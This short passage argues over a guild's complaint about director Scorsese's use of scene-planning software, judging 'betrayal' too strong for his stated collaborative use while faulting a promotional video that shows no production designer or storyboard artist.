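Scorsese promised in his statement to use the software collaboratively, and no one has shown that he used it any other way, so "betrayal" is too strong a word for his known use of it. The guild has a better case against the video. Reports of the video mention Scorsese, the company's staff and Michael Ovitz, but no production designer or storyboard artist. Directors who watch it to learn how to plan a scene see how quickly a description becomes a picture, but they do not see a designer change that picture.
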